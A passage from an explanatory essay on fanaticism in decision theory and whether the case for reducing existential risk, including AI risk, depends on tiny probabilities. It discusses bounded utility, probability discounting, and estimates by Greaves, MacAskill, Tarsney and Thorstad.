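Bostrom's figures then lose their importance. Suppose that one policy makes a finite future of 10⁵² lives much more likely, while another does nothing for that future but raises the chance of an infinite payoff by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The second policy is better, and it would still be better if the finite future held 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁰⁰. Ruling out infinite payoffs does not avoid the problem, because a similar argument shows that any chance of playing a gamble like G is better than every sure finite good.

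Bostrom's advice to reduce existential risk might still be right, whether we consider finite or infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas borrow his phrase "empirical stabilizing assumption" for the idea that whatever is best for finite payoffs is also roughly best overall. A flourishing civilisation in the far future would be better placed than we are to find an infinite payoff, if one is possible, and it is hard to see how we could pursue one except by helping our descendants.

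The reasons for it would be very different. The main reason to prevent climate change, for example, might be the chance that somebody will one day achieve infinite value, rather than the benefit to many generations. The assumption might also eventually fail. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. They could build a magnificent finite utopia. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs instead, even as their hopes shrank.

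### Which principle to give up

Russell challenged the use of Beckstead and Thomas's principle about distant galaxies and Wilkinson's principle about learning as premises for fanaticism, but he finds both principles attractive in themselves. He gives a reason to want a principle about learning. Suppose you can take a gamble, decline it, or learn more and then take it only if it looks at least as good as declining. The third option should be at least as good as declining outright. But if fanaticism is true, a gamble can be worse than declining before you learn more, yet look at least as good whatever you learn. The third option then always leads you to take the gamble, so it is worse than declining.

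Opponents of fanaticism can keep the principles by adopting one of three views, though Russell finds them all strange. The first gives each region of the universe its own ceiling on utility and adds the regions together. Distant events then never affect how we rank options here, but a galaxy can become so full of value that no improvement there would make up for a large loss here. The second puts a single ceiling on the total, so the ranking of options here can depend on what exists elsewhere, even when we know exactly what that is. The third, Tarsney's, has no ceilings and compares gambles only by stochastic dominance, but it often can't rank a long shot against a sure good.

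Bottomley and Williamson are also sceptical of fanaticism in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024). In *Rational risk-aversion* (2023), they argued that expected utility theory forbids a range of reasonable preferences. A similar objection applies to Wilkinson's scale independence. Someone might reasonably choose a 0.9 chance of saving two lives over saving one for certain, but prefer saving one billion lives for certain to a 0.9 chance of saving two billion.

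### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility avoids both infinity obsession and the conflict over G. It also has formal support, since Kosonen shows that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require it. Its implications for Bostrom's argument depend on how high the bound is.

A simple bounded scale gives *n* lives a utility of *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*), which approaches a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at *k* lives. The table treats Bostrom's two cuts in risk as gambles that are unlikely to succeed, and shows how many lives saved for certain would be equally good. In the second case the chance of success is 10⁻²², which includes Bostrom's 1 per cent confidence in the larger estimate.

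| Lives at which utility is half its ceiling (*k*) | Cut of 10⁻⁸, 10¹⁶ lives at stake | Cut of 10⁻²⁰, 10⁵² lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | about 10⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10²⁰ | about 10⁸ | about 0.01 |
| 10⁴⁰ | about 10⁸ | about 10¹⁸ |
| No ceiling | 10⁸ | 10³⁰ |

The smaller cut is worth almost nothing if the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is high, Bostrom's conclusion holds in both cases, even though fanaticism is false. Saving a billion people for certain is better than the smaller cut only if *k* is below about 10³¹.

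A ceiling low enough to block long shots also affects ordinary gambles. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10¹⁰ years of happy life already take a person very close to the ceiling, and a fair coin decides what they get:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years add so little utility that one second of misery can make A the better option, even though no tiny probabilities are involved. Raising the ceiling on utility only moves the problem to larger numbers, and it makes more long shots worth taking again.

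Bounded utility can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report an equally good past but cannot quite rule out that some earlier generation faked the records. If the past was that good, utility is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose an act that would help a few people only if the records were faked.

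A rule that avoids fanaticism about losses must limit how bad an outcome can be, as well as how good. The limit on badness is harder to believe in, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there have already been many.

Without an upper limit on value, risk aversion does not prevent fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, the best-known rival to expected utility theory, a risk-averse person gives a small chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability. But the weight is still above zero, so a large enough payoff makes up for it.

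### Ignoring small probabilities

Discounting small probabilities seems a more direct solution. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would give full weight to a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives and no weight to a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁵².

A cut in existential risk differs somewhat from that sort of gamble, because survival may be likely with or without it. If humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.8 to 0.8 plus 10⁻²⁰, a rule for ignoring only unlikely outcomes does not exclude the increase. Dismissing such a small cut requires applying the threshold to the chance of making a difference.

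It is also unclear what should count as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a half chance of ten happy years. If those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each way has a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignores every outcome below it should not care whether they get the ten years.

Kosonen also objects that people who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps, which are sequences of choices that lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ and prefers a 10⁻⁸ chance of a vast prize to a modest sure good. They hold a ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning that gamble. Their overall chance of the vast prize is 10⁻¹¹, which they ignore, so they pay a little to swap the ticket for a one in 1,000 chance of the modest good. If they win, they pay again to exchange the modest good for the gamble. Whatever happens, they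 would have done better to keep the first ticket and their money.

### Ignoring the tails

Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the rule before criticising it. In their version, tail discounting, a payoff is extreme if the chance of getting one at least as good, or the chance of getting one at least as bad, is below the threshold. Tail discounting ranks gambles by their expected value with the extreme payoffs left out, and uses those payoffs only to break ties. This solves the problem of the ten happy years, because dividing an outcome into finer versions does not make it extreme.

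With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the verdicts on Bostrom's two long shots are nearly the same as before. The 10⁻⁸ chance counts almost in full, and the 10⁻²⁰ chance only breaks ties. If survival is already likely, any increase in its probability again keeps its weight, however small. In the coin toss, tail discounting favours the 10⁸⁰ happy years, since a one-half chance is far above the threshold.

Tail discounting runs into trouble near its probability threshold. Suppose one option would create 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, and another would create a single life with a probability a trillionth of a per cent above it. Under tail discounting, the first option is no better than the second.

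The rule also allows long shots just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some larger payoff is still better. Anyone who objects to a gamble at the lower probability is unlikely to find one at the higher probability more acceptable. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable, but they do not develop the idea.

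### Two islands

Kowalczyk argues against all of these rules with an example. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one, and a captain has time to sail to only one island. She is certain to reach the small island if she tries, but has a one in three chance of reaching the large one.

Suppose first that she does not know who is where, and that every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. Sailing to the small island gives each person a 3 in 15 chance of rescue. Sailing to the large island gives each a 4 in 15 chance, which seems better. It should not matter which people are saved, so the large island is still the better choice even if she knows who is on it.

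The same reasoning works for any numbers. With a billion people on the small island, 10⁵⁰ on the large one and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of reaching it, sailing to the large island raises each person's chance of rescue from about 10⁻⁴¹ to about 10⁻²⁰. Even people who discount small probabilities for themselves should prefer a greater chance of rescue to a smaller one. An opponent of fanaticism who denies that sailing to the large island is better must either go against the interests of everyone involved or care which people are saved. Kosonen finds a similar problem when bounded utility is applied to the sum of everyone's well-being. It can then favour options that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

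Kowalczyk's principles also contradict each other when there are infinitely many possible people. One rescue plan can then give everyone in an infinite row a better chance of rescue than another plan, although both save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities. Restricting a principle to finite cases would remove the contradiction, but it raises Russell's worry that such limits are arbitrary.

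Kowalczyk replies that it may be indeterminate which principle to restrict. He compares this with Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. There are fewer if leaving out some members always makes a collection smaller, but equally many if two collections are the same size whenever their members can be paired off. Both tests work for finite collections, and people still trust them there even though they give different answers for infinite ones. Fanaticism about rescues would be true whichever principle was restricted.

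Even if this reply works, the argument covers only rescues. The people on Kowalczyk's islands exist and will die if nobody comes, whereas most of Bostrom's 10⁵² people will never exist if humanity dies out. Extending the argument to them requires assuming, as Bostrom did, that creating a good life matters in the same way as saving one. An opponent of fanaticism doesn't have to accept that assumption.

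## Whether the case for reducing existential risk needs tiny probabilities

Bostrom used tiny probabilities to show how small a reduction in existential risk can be and still be worth making. If real efforts can reduce the risk by much more, his advice might be right whether or not fanaticism is true.

### Three probabilities

People who argue about whether the case needs tiny probabilities can have any of three probabilities in mind. The largest is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens, such as the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent that Bostrom called typical. A smaller one is the chance that a large effort by a whole society prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The smallest is the chance that one person's donation or career prevents one.

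The fanaticism objection, as Russell raised it, is about a minute chance of making a difference, not the chance of catastrophe. Worrying about a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is not fanatical. The chance of making a difference depends on who is choosing and how much they can spend.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give numbers from which one can work out all three. (A version of the paper also appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.) They assume a 0.1 per cent chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, which they consider very conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending then lowers the risk by

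0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme and, if the effect is proportional, lowers the risk by one in ten billion. (The paper prints $10 billion at this point, but the result fits the $1 billion used earlier.)

Greaves and MacAskill make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. The table shows their rounded figures and the share of a $10,000 gift, calculated in the same way.

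| Danger | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | Cut in risk from the whole programme | Cut from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ for $1 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pandemics | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for $250 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Asteroids over 10 km wide | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² for $1.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The AI figures are the most favourable and also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves. The surveys they cite put the risk at 1 to 10 per cent, and some recent estimates are higher. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than existential catastrophe. If the risk were 25 per cent and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the probability of catastrophe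 would fall by one in 400, and a $10,000 gift would account for one in 40 million. But Greaves and MacAskill assumed a reduction of a hundredth when the only major foundation focusing on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it, and extra money usually achieves less as a field grows.

Even for asteroids, where the evidence is better, estimates differ enormously. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk. That reduction is about 150,000 times as large as the one in the table and costs 17 times as much.

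### Seat belts and votes

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism "one of the most plausible ways" in which their argument might fail. They reply first that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable consequences, relying on Beckstead and Thomas's trades and the strange results of timidity. Their second reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply. Driving 500 miles carries a risk of death of about one in a million, as does cycling 35 miles, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. They argue that society's chance of affecting the far future is well above one in a million.

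In the table, only the AI programme passes this test. The pandemic programme falls just short of one in a million, and the asteroid programme falls short by a factor of about 300,000. Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individual donors. The closest everyday case they find to a chance of one in ten billion is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive. This lowers the risk of death by roughly one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason.

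A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a driver gives up almost nothing by wearing a seat belt, whereas fanaticism is troubling when somebody gives up a great and certain good. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, bednets save a life for about $4,000, and they assume that this rate would hold even for very large sums. The $1 billion could therefore save 250,000 people. Many people would find it fanatical to give up those lives for a one in 100,000 chance that AI safety spending prevents a catastrophe, even though that probability is ten times the one in the driving example. The charge of fanaticism is much harder to sustain if the chance is one in 400.

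Seat belts also protect the same person repeatedly. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime takes the one-in-a-million risk a thousand times, so always wearing a belt guards against a total risk of about one in 1,000. A donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years reaches a combined probability of only 4 × 10⁻⁹ on the cautious estimate.

Voting is a closer comparison because all the votes affect one result. In the EA Forum comments on Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, one reader said that if an act is fanatical unless it is likely to matter on its own, then voting, buying less chicken and going to a single lecture are all fanatical. Another replied that giving to health charities for decades will probably save a life, whereas a career spent on existential risk will probably not prevent a catastrophe. That difference is real, but a lifetime of votes will probably never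 decide a national election either, and most people do not think voting is fanatical. However, an hour spent voting is a much smaller sacrifice than a quarter of a million lives.

### Small changes to middling probabilities

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks that talk of "tiny probabilities" misdescribes both voting and existential risk. A candidate has some middling chance of winning, and one person's vote raises it slightly. Humanity likewise has a fair chance of surviving and a fair chance of not surviving, and a donation slightly raises the chance of surviving. In both cases, the probabilities with and without the act are ordinary, and only the difference between them is tiny. Tarsney argues that altruists should care about how well things turn out, not about whether their own act made the difference.

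This is why tail discounting can give full weight to a slight rise in the chance of survival. But describing the choice differently doesn't remove the unease. Tarsney expects that anyone who dislikes long shots will also dislike giving up a great deal for a tiny shift in probability.

He then proves that nobody can consistently refuse all such shifts. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to moving a one-in-a-million probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however large the gap between the outcomes. A wheel has a million equally likely numbers, and at first 1,000,001 people will be saved whichever number comes up. The person can make a series of changes. The first saves one more life on every number except number 1, where it saves a million fewer. The second does the same but takes the million lives from number 2, and so on through all the numbers. The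 person welcomes each change, because it saves one more life on all the other numbers and the chance of losing the million is only one in a million. After a million changes, each number has gained 999,999 lives and lost a million, so 1,000,000 people will be saved whatever happens, one fewer than at the start.

The person must therefore either prefer saving fewer people for certain or have circular preferences. Tarsney grants that a circle with a million steps, or 10¹⁵ steps for someone who ignores only smaller shifts, is less embarrassing than a short one, but he still considers it a serious drawback.

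His argument for even a weak form of fanaticism also assumes that a person can rank every pair of gambles. He is inclined to reject that assumption, so he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is true. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow gaps in their preferences. Someone with no fixed view about the wheel may accept the first 999,999 changes, as long as they refuse the last, which would leave them worse off than when they began. On this view, a donor may often choose the certain good over a small cut in existential risk, but would not be irrational to choose the cut.

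### Events that undo the benefit

Besides the small chance of making a difference, the case for reducing existential risk can also depend on a small chance that the future will be vast. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives depends on the possibility of space settlement or conscious computers. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ leaves out both. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety is worth 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets, 0.02 for pandemics and 0.00003 for asteroids. Spending on AI safety therefore beats bednets even without a vast future, but spending on asteroids does not.

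In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines how much the case for reducing existential risk depends on vast futures when the benefits can fade. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would yield about 10,000 QALYs, or years of life in full health. He values the other option, research to reduce existential risk, by its effects more than a thousand years from now.

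To estimate the chance that the research makes a difference, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its work to that goal. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, out of roughly 10¹⁶ that humanity will do in that time, so its proportional share of the one-point increase is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney calls this estimate almost certainly far too pessimistic and says he could justify raising it by several orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply 10⁻⁸ for the same money, which is 500,000 times as high.

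Even if the research saves humanity, later events may cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that it saved. Or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species might have taken its place anyway. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant rate *r* per year. The chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*), so the expected value of the research is

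*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and *v*(*t*) is the value of having a civilisation at time *t*.

In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The value *v* is then constant, so the integral is about *pv* ÷ *r*. With ten billion people alive at a time, the research beats the health programmes only if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below about one in 50 million.

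In Tarsney's growth model, humanity spreads to the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. In the "Space Opera" version, people live on planets, about 300 million to a star, and the research has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3 per cent a century. In the "Dyson Spheres" version, computers around each star use its energy to run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives at once.

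The next table applies his formula to a nullifying risk of 0.1 per cent a year (roughly 10 per cent a century), the lower of the two figures Bostrom called typical.

| Use of $1 million | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|
| Public health | 10,000 |
| Research, if humanity stays on Earth | about 0.2 |
| Research, in the Space Opera version | about 3.5 |
| Research, in the Dyson Spheres version | about 10¹⁶ |

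The last figure is so large that even if the chance of a future with Dyson spheres is only one in a million, the research is still worth about 10¹⁰ QALYs, a million times as much as the health programmes. But the chance that the money both saves humanity and leads to such a future is then 2 × 10⁻²⁰, close to the smaller of Bostrom's two cuts in risk. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the probability of Dyson spheres might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that such judgements are partly subjective.

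He concludes that longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. For others, it may depend on favourable facts about the future, such as a low rate of nullifying events, or on "a tolerance for Pascalian fanaticism". This result is due in large part to his very low value of *p*. With a larger *p*, the research could have the higher expected value even without Dyson spheres.

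### Required and optional long shots

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) offers a way to separate long shots that people must take from those they may decline. He proposes that an option is irrational only if another stochastically dominates it. As in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt, a long shot with a higher expected value can dominate a sure good if there is enough background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about value that the choice cannot affect. More extreme long shots need more background uncertainty to dominate.

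Wilkinson reports that, on Tarsney's view, our actual uncertainty is great enough to require us to take long shots with probabilities down to at least 10⁻⁹. Bostrom's probability of 10⁻⁸ is within that range, so a person would have to choose that long shot over a sure good with a lower expected value. A long shot at his 10⁻²⁰ is far below the range and may be optional. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion AI programme is well within it. Their $10,000 donation, at 10⁻¹⁰, is just below it, and the same donation to asteroid detection is far below it.

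The limit is only approximate. Tarsney thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough to require spending on reducing existential risk whenever that spending has the higher expected value, even in his $1 million comparison. But he calls such cases borderline, because other reasonable probability estimates would make the spending optional.

Kosonen argues that the case for longtermism holds even if people ignore small probabilities altogether. In a 2023 paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, she considers the objections that extinction is too unlikely to count, that a vast future is too unlikely, and that any one act is too unlikely to make a difference. Estimates of some extinction risks are well above any plausible threshold for ignoring them. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate also suggests that the future could be large enough to support the case even without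 its most speculative versions.

The objection about making a difference is harder to answer. Kosonen replies that people who each ignore their own small contribution can do badly as a group. Suppose a million donors could fund the $1 billion AI programme with $1,000 each, and each gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹¹. If they all ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, nobody gives, and the group misses a risk reduction of one in 100,000, which none of them would have ignored. This is a good reason for a government, or a group that can agree on a plan, to consider its total effect. The reply is weaker for a lone donor whose gift won't influence anyone else's, because that donor's choice changes the risk by only 10⁻¹¹.

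### Later risks

All these estimates may make reducing existential risk look more valuable than it is. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that people who believe the risk is high should value reducing it much less than Bostrom did.

In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and each century that it survives is worth *v*. The future is then worth

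*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that an effort removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for the rest, or *v* ÷ *r* in all. The effort is therefore worth

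*fr* × *v* ÷ *r* = *fv*.

Even removing all of this century's existential risk adds only one century's worth of value, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so the gain is the same whether the risk is high or low.

In a later paper on the arithmetic of existential risk, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk. Bostrom multiplied it by the 10¹⁶ lives that the Earth could support over a billion years, so it must be an increase in the chance of surviving ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires a risk below two in a million per century. An effort that helps only in this century can't make the risk that low in all the others. Thorstad adds that the usual figures are based on future populations close to the largest possible,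 though people may choose to have far fewer children.

If the total risk in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example is 20 per cent in every century, a cut of 10⁻⁵ removes a fraction 5 × 10⁻⁵ of this century's risk. With ten billion lives in each century, that is worth 500,000 lives. Spending the same $1 billion on bednets would save 250,000. The AI programme is still better, but by a factor of two instead of thousands, so a modest error in the estimates could reverse the result.

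Defenders of longtermism can answer that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. The future would then be as long as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall in risk, and Tarsney also treats it as speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI, and most of the dangers that now worry people were unimaginable a century ago. But Tarsney notes that uncertainty about the rate of catastrophes makes a long future more likely, because surviving for many centuries would be evidence that the rate was low all along.

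Thorstad's argument therefore makes the case depend on tiny probabilities again only if a lasting calm is very unlikely. Suppose the calm would begin after this century and last for as long as the Earth is habitable, allowing 10¹⁷ lives at ten billion a century. Someone who gives this a one in ten chance can value the AI programme at 10¹¹ lives without relying on any probability smaller than about one in a million. Someone who gives it a one in a million chance can value the programme at 10⁶ lives. That is twice its value without the calm, but the extra value comes from a one in 10¹¹ chance that the $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and the calm then follows.
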